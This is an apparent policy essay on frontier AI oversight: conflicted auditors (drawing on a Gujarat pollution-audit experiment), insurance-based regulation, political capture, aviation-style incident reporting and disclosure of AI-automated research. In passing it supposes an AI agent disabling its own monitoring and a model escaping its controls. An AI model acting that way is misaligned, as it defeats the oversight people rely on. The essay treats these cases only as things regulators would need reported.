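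Other industries would lobby an AI regulator alongside AI companies. Dean Ball, whose *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator, thinks technology companies have seldom sought rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens. A regulator with broad powers over AI would give all of them one place to ask for protection. Ball prefers several competing private bodies that government authorises. His argument is strongest against a regulator that rules on every use of AI and weaker against one that rules only on catastrophic risk, because a lawyers' association has little to gain from influencing how AI is tested for hacking ability.

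### When companies hire their own auditors

Private bodies have their own problem, because their income usually comes from the companies they judge. Most credit-rating agencies, for example, charge the company that issues a bond for rating it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged issuers and the other investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

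Outside checks on the raters can also meet resistance. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American insurance regulators, released a paper suggesting that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than public ones. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, investment groups and newer rating agencies objected so strongly that the association retracted the paper. *An NAIC plan to second-guess bond ratings is ‘nonsensical’, insurers say* reported a similar reaction from insurers and members of Congress to the association's proposal to overrule ratings it thought unreasonable. A higher rating lets insurers hold less capital in reserve, which gives them a reason to resist strict ratings even on bonds they buy themselves.

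### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting plants have had to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The audit system was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, let each team audit at most 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

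The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, a procedure known as a back-check.
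- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

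Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from choosing more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

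The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

The researchers introduced the experiment's four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began. The estimated fall in pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less. Collusion between auditors and back-checkers may also take longer than the experiment's two years to develop. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

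### Licensed verifiers and the White House Accord

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect licences and competition to keep private verifiers honest. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are fit to fly. Another, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says government would decide how much risk is acceptable. Verifiers therefore couldn't win customers by lowering the standard.

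Boeing is an awkward example for this defence, because American regulators had let the company's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Gujarat is also a problem for the defence. The state had official pollution limits, certified auditors and 42 competing firms in the first year of the experiment. The limits stayed in place, but the auditors falsified the readings, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

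Reputation could help more in AI, because a verifier with a few famous clients has a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they also note that American financial auditing still needed government oversight to maintain its quality, even though it was already highly concentrated.

The government could adapt the Gujarat reforms to AI. The official who licenses verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund. Another team could rerun a fifth of each verifier's tests. If a verifier had falsified 5 results out of 50, and the team chose 10 at random to repeat, it would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one false result.

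Some parts of Gujarat's approach would be harder to copy for AI. Honest teams testing the same model can get different results because they gave it different tools, while competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same water. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries. Above all, someone would have to act on a bad report, as Gujarat's regulator did with its worst polluters.

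The White House Accord has none of these safeguards, because each company hires its own auditor and a bad report carries no penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design Larkfield's safety controls and then assess them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by an executive at the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

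Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, as her article discloses. Rules requiring accredited auditors would bring such firms customers and keep out some of their rivals, much as Stigler would have predicted. Both writers are still right about the gaps, which anyone can confirm by reading the two-page accord.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on developers. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They model this on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That reform left companies paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the SEC supported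 requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the requirement wasn't adopted. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they could gain from more auditing.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. A verifier that wrongly calls Larkfield safe keeps its fee, but an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay Larkfield's victims. The insurer would still need experts to inspect Larkfield, but they would work for an insurer that could lose money if they were too lenient.

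Trout (2024) proposed a government-run version in which every developer above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for riskier runs. An article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) uses fire insurance to explain why insurers might invest in safety when their customers don't. A homeowner has little reason to count the protection that fireproofing her house gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street does. Trout develops the theory further in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout is affiliated with a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund that paper.

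This plan works less well for the largest risks, because an insurer loses only as much as its policy covers. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. Preventing that damage is worth $50 million a year to society. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

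Insurers may not want to cover AI either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A registry could supply some of the missing information, but insurers would still have to verify it.

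### Who pays for DIGIT

New York's DIGIT also gets its money from the companies it oversees. The statute, as the New York State Senate publishes it, divides DIGIT's costs pro rata among large developers and bars any developer that hasn't paid from operating a frontier model in the state.

This charge resembles Gujarat's central fund more than an auditor's fee, because Larkfield can't take its money to a more lenient office. Suppose DIGIT costs $6 million a year and six developers pay $1 million each. If one leaves New York, the other five pay $1.2 million each and DIGIT loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to please any of them. But the developers have a reason to lobby against a larger budget. The FDA's fees give companies more influence, because Congress renews them every five years, after the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

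### Governments that punish or protect

Politicians can also capture an oversight body to protect their allies or punish companies they dislike. They can protect allies by doing nothing, as when the president and Senate left the FEC without enough members to enforce the law. Punishing a company usually requires an adjudicator that can withhold something the company needs.

In September 1972 President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have problems renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of his political allies had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both after a long and expensive legal fight. Even a failed challenge can make it expensive for a company to criticise the government.

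An official with the power to approve frontier models could do similar damage by delaying Larkfield's model for two months while a rival launched its own. The official might also hint that approval would come sooner if the model's answers about the president were more favourable. The evidence about dangerous abilities would often be classified, so outsiders would struggle to tell a real security concern from revenge. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, Congress can do little to protect the head of a federal agency with such powers from a president who wants a particular answer. Splitting the work among private verifiers would help only if the government couldn't use their licences to pressure them.

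A government has fewer ways to hurt a company through a registry than through an adjudicator, but it could still leak Larkfield's trade secrets, investigate only its critics' filings, or stop publishing figures that embarrass its friends. Public filings offer some protection against selective investigation. If officials pursued Larkfield over a blank field, anyone with a copy of the register could check how many other developers had left the same field blank.

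## Ways to join a registry to an adjudicator

A legislature that wants both a registry and an adjudicator has to decide what sends a case from the registry to the adjudicator. If officials choose their own cases, they can spare a friend or pursue a critic. A law can limit that choice by defining what starts a case, such as an incomplete filing, a random draw, a referral from registry staff to a prosecutor or court, or a developer's report of an incident or a dangerous capability.

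### Refusing incomplete filings

If Larkfield leaves out the date a promised test finished, the registry can send the filing back and bar the company from using the model until it supplies the date. Officials have little discretion to abuse. But a refusal matters only if the company needs an accepted filing to do something it wants to do.

Refusing incomplete filings also delays a developer that honestly leaves the date blank because it never finished the test, while letting through one that invents a date. The EU's chemicals register shows that someone has to examine even the filings that look complete.

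### Auditing a random sample

A random draw gives every filing some chance of being audited, and a government can't easily aim it at its critics. Suppose a registry receives 60 risk reports a year and audits 12 of them. Larkfield's one false report has a 20% chance of being chosen. If an auditor who reads it has an 80% chance of spotting the lie, the chance of detection is 16%. A company that files one false report a year for three years has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once.

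Sampling makes most sense when there are thousands of filers, but there are so few frontier developers that officials could examine all of them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for a federal law, proposes this. Government teams would test the models and inspect the safety practices of every company that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Licensed private verifiers might later take over some of the checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks. Only the government could impose penalties or decide whether a framework was good enough.

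Most of these examinations would follow a schedule, so Larkfield could tidy up before each one. The back-checks in Gujarat worked partly because nobody announced them. Examiners could visit every developer and still choose at random when to arrive and which tests to repeat.

An audit is also expensive, and its findings don't punish anyone until somebody acts on them.

### Referring cases to a prosecutor or court

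Registry staff can refer a possible violation to an official who can sue. A court then holds the hearing, so the registry doesn't need its own judges. In September 2026, senators moved to have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC already has lawyers and investigators, but since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss its members.

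Referral fails if either office does nothing. Registry staff may not notice the violation or may decide not to pass it on, and New York's DIGIT only has to consider telling the attorney general. A prosecutor who receives the file may give priority to cases with visible victims.

Referral is also too slow when a model is already causing damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let named senior officials halt a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of current or imminent severe harm. Larkfield could lose up to three days' use of its model before a judge became involved.

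### Reviewing incidents and dangerous capabilities

A law could instead require an investigation whenever a developer reports a serious incident, or a test result above a set level. Officials then couldn't ignore an awkward report. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, which would supply some of the necessary information.

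Suppose a model's success on 10 of 20 hacking tasks triggers a review. Larkfield can avoid the review by not running the tasks, or by giving the model too little computing power to do well. The law could close the first gap by setting dates for the tests and requiring a review when a result is missing. Closing the second gap would take experts in testing.

Companies can also argue that an event doesn't count as an incident. ARI's blueprint would let examiners act on a whistleblower's warning too, so an investigation wouldn't depend entirely on the company's report. But if every report led to an investigation, trivial ones could overwhelm the examiners, so the law would have to define carefully how severe an incident must be to be investigated.

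### Three aviation agencies

People who fear punishment tend not to report incidents. American aviation has dealt with this for half a century by dividing oversight among three agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and punishes those who break them. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards.

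The NTSB has strong powers to find out what happened in a crash, but it can't fine an airline for an unsafe flight. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets NTSB staff enter a crash site, inspect records and decide how to test the wreckage. Since 2024 they have also been able to demand the design data they need to simulate an accident. An AI board with similar powers could read Larkfield's logs after the June incident and publish the cause, while another office decided whether to punish the company.

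Separation also lets investigators criticise the regulator. The FAA runs air traffic control, so its own staff may have contributed to a crash. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to The Air Current, the NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation "does not embrace the principles of open communication". If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have been judging itself. An AI regulator would also be judging itself if it investigated harm caused by a model it had cleared.

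The separation isn't complete, because the NTSB also hears appeals from people the FAA has punished.

### Keeping candour apart from punishment

The FAA set up its reporting programme in April 1975, after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Within months it arranged for NASA to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party could better protect people's anonymity and would therefore receive more reports.

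Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and removes anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else. According to NASA, the reviewers include pilots and retired air traffic controllers, so they can understand what she describes.

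Several rules protect her and limit that protection:

- The FAA can't use her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes those on with the name attached.
- If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule. It won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years. She gets no waiver if the event was a crime or an accident, or showed that she wasn't competent to fly.
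- The U.S. Code bars NTSB accident reports from lawsuits for damages, but some courts admit the factual parts and exclude only the board's opinion on the cause, as CSH Law's *What Information from an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains.
- If the attorney general finds signs that someone caused a crash on purpose, the NTSB must let the FBI take the lead, under another section of the U.S. Code. The board can continue its own investigation.

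An AI version could protect a Larkfield engineer who accidentally left an agent connected to the internet, but not an executive who deliberately skipped the promised tests. Anonymity would be harder to preserve. A report about flying at the wrong altitude could come from any of many pilots, but a detailed account of an agent disabling its monitoring might point to one of half a dozen companies, and perhaps to one team. So reporters would have to rely more on the promise not to punish them.

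The FAA also has a policy of forgoing fines when a company detects its own violation, promptly discloses it and makes sure it doesn't happen again.

### Recommendations that wait for years

The main objection to separation is that the body that understands the danger can't make anyone fix it. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed 25 years of the NTSB's aviation recommendations, 1,396 of which went to the FAA. For nearly a quarter of those, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation because the FAA's response was unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had so far received an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than a decade.

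In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring programmes for charter flights and similar services. It has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people. Nobody can say how many of those deaths the change would have prevented, because recorders mainly help investigators, and monitoring prevents accidents only if it reveals bad habits in time.

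Most recommendations eventually succeed. Across all kinds of transport, the NTSB closed 67 in 2025 with an acceptable result and nine with an unacceptable one, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. Some refusals also have a good reason, because the FAA must weigh the costs and benefits of a major rule, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety.

Even when a regulator adopts a recommendation, the rule can take years. In 2018 the NTSB recommended cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA issued the rule in February 2026, and it covers only newly built aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. An AI regulator that took eight years could be acting in 2026 on advice that predates the release of GPT-2.

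To keep the government from ignoring the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Congress requires the transportation secretary to say within 90 days whether the department will adopt each recommendation, and to give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the answers. An AI law could similarly give an attorney general 90 days to accept or reject a referral in writing. This duty exposes inaction but doesn't end it. In July 2026, half a year after the board made 50 recommendations about the Washington collision, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) credited Congress with significant steps but complained that many serious gaps remained.

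### When concealment pays

A company that cares only about money will conceal a violation if its gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by everything it would lose if caught:

gain > chance of detection × (fine + other losses)

Suppose Larkfield earns $10 billion a year and finds a dangerous fault just before releasing a model. If it reports the fault, it loses two weeks of revenue, or about $384 million. Even if Larkfield were certain to be fined, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be about 0.26% of that loss.

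These figures are illustrative. The table multiplies three possible fines by three chances of detection.

| Fine | 10% chance | 50% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a repeat violation) | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $300 million (3% of revenue, as in the EU) | $30 million | $150 million | $300 million |

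None of these amounts reaches $384 million, but that figure overstates the gain because revenue isn't profit, Larkfield would still be selling its older models, and many customers would buy the new one two weeks later. If the real gain is a tenth as large, $38.4 million, the EU-sized fine deters concealment once the chance of detection exceeds about 13%. The two American fines wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

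Larkfield could also lose customers and its best researchers, and face lawsuits, and these losses may matter more than the fine. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, they would have to exceed $383 million to outweigh a gain of $38.4 million. A scandal could plausibly cost a company 4% of its annual revenue, but Larkfield might also persuade itself that nobody would find out.

Legislators can raise the penalty for concealment without setting one enormous fine. The Senate bill from Schatz and Warner would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year. A regulator could also halt the model. A two-week halt would cost Larkfield about as much as the delay it had tried to avoid. But if the chance of detection were 10%, the halt would have to last 20 weeks to cancel out the expected gain.

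The same arithmetic explains why the FAA is lenient towards those who report violations. If Larkfield pays the same fine whether it confesses or gets caught, confessing only makes the fine certain. Leaving aside its other losses, it has a reason to confess only if the fine for a reported violation is less than the chance of detection times the fine for a hidden one. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine for a hidden violation must be more than ten times the fine for a reported one. ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but would penalise knowingly false statements.

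### Adding powers later

A government could start with a registry, learn from the filings and add an adjudicator later. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law on roughly these grounds, writing that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of American AI policy.

There is a practical reason to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. If a law required those audits immediately, auditors would have to use whatever tests they had, and companies could defend those tests as the official standard.

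But the later powers may never be granted. Congress took 40 years to require the EPA to rule on every new chemical. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while companies and the White House went ahead with voluntary measures, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards, arguing that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without them. A registry might weaken the pressure for stronger rules, because legislators can point to it as proof that they have acted.

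Congress could also stop the states from adding anything. A draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

New York offers a more hopeful example. Its first law hasn't taken effect, but there is already a second bill, which would add independent audits by state-licensed firms and might limit developers' computing power (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert*).

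Even without an AI law, officials may use other powers to judge models. In August 2026, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Delaying the creation of an adjudicator may therefore leave developers facing decisions with no published standard.

Mistakes in early rules can also persist, because other legislators copy those rules. CSIS notes that a possible federal bill is already drawing on the core of the state laws. The threshold of 10^26 operations has spread from California to New York, Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, although Kaplan's evidence suggests that it misses some of the most capable models. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly, then replace it with a measure of capability.

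Legislators can reduce both risks by writing the later stages into the first law. Illinois did this with its audits, which begin in 2028 without another vote. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review of any mistakes. But an expiry date would also let opponents end oversight by doing nothing, much as empty seats halted the FEC's enforcement.

### Sharing New York's confidential reports

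States can also share reports so that more officials can act on them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send its confidential AI reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets DIGIT, which is part of New York's financial regulator, send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. DIGIT may consider how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues and whether agencies need to coordinate.

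Sharing reports among state attorneys general would help with incidents that cross state borders. It would also make the system harder to capture, because Larkfield would have to persuade several attorneys general, instead of one, to ignore a report. Another state could investigate under its consumer protection law even if it had no AI law.

If reports are shared, more people could leak one that describes how a model escaped its controls. New York's public-records exemption can't bind another state, so before sending a report, DIGIT would need to know that each recipient could keep it secret. Developers might also write less in their reports if they expected them to be shared widely. Researchers and journalists would still learn nothing from the exchange unless some of the findings became public.

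### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October 2026, ARI proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) described the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look while a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* similarly asks companies to publish information on the trend toward automation and Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risk.

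ARI's August blueprint gives three reasons for treating automated AI research separately. First, it could speed up every other danger, perhaps faster than officials can revise their standards. Second, people see less of the work as AI does more of it, so the filings should start before that happens. Third, nobody yet knows whether progress will accelerate or stall when AI improves AI, and companies hold most of the evidence.

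Under that blueprint, developers would report to the government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change. ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. The filings would state how much computing power went to autonomous research and what share of the AI's work a person had examined. Most of this information would stay confidential, but developers would publish summaries about safety, evaluation and human oversight.

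Suppose Larkfield's agents make 10,000 changes to its code each week, and 20 engineers can each review 100 of them properly. The engineers then check 20% of the changes. If the agents' output doubles and the team stays the same size, the share falls to 10%, even though nobody at Larkfield has relaxed a rule. A registry would show the fall within a quarter, and a law could require an examination when it happens.

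Larkfield could keep the share at 20% by telling its engineers to review twice as fast. ARI therefore wants companies to report whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge each change, and whether they can and do step in before the company uses the change. An examiner could check those answers by choosing some approved changes at random and asking the engineers why they approved them.
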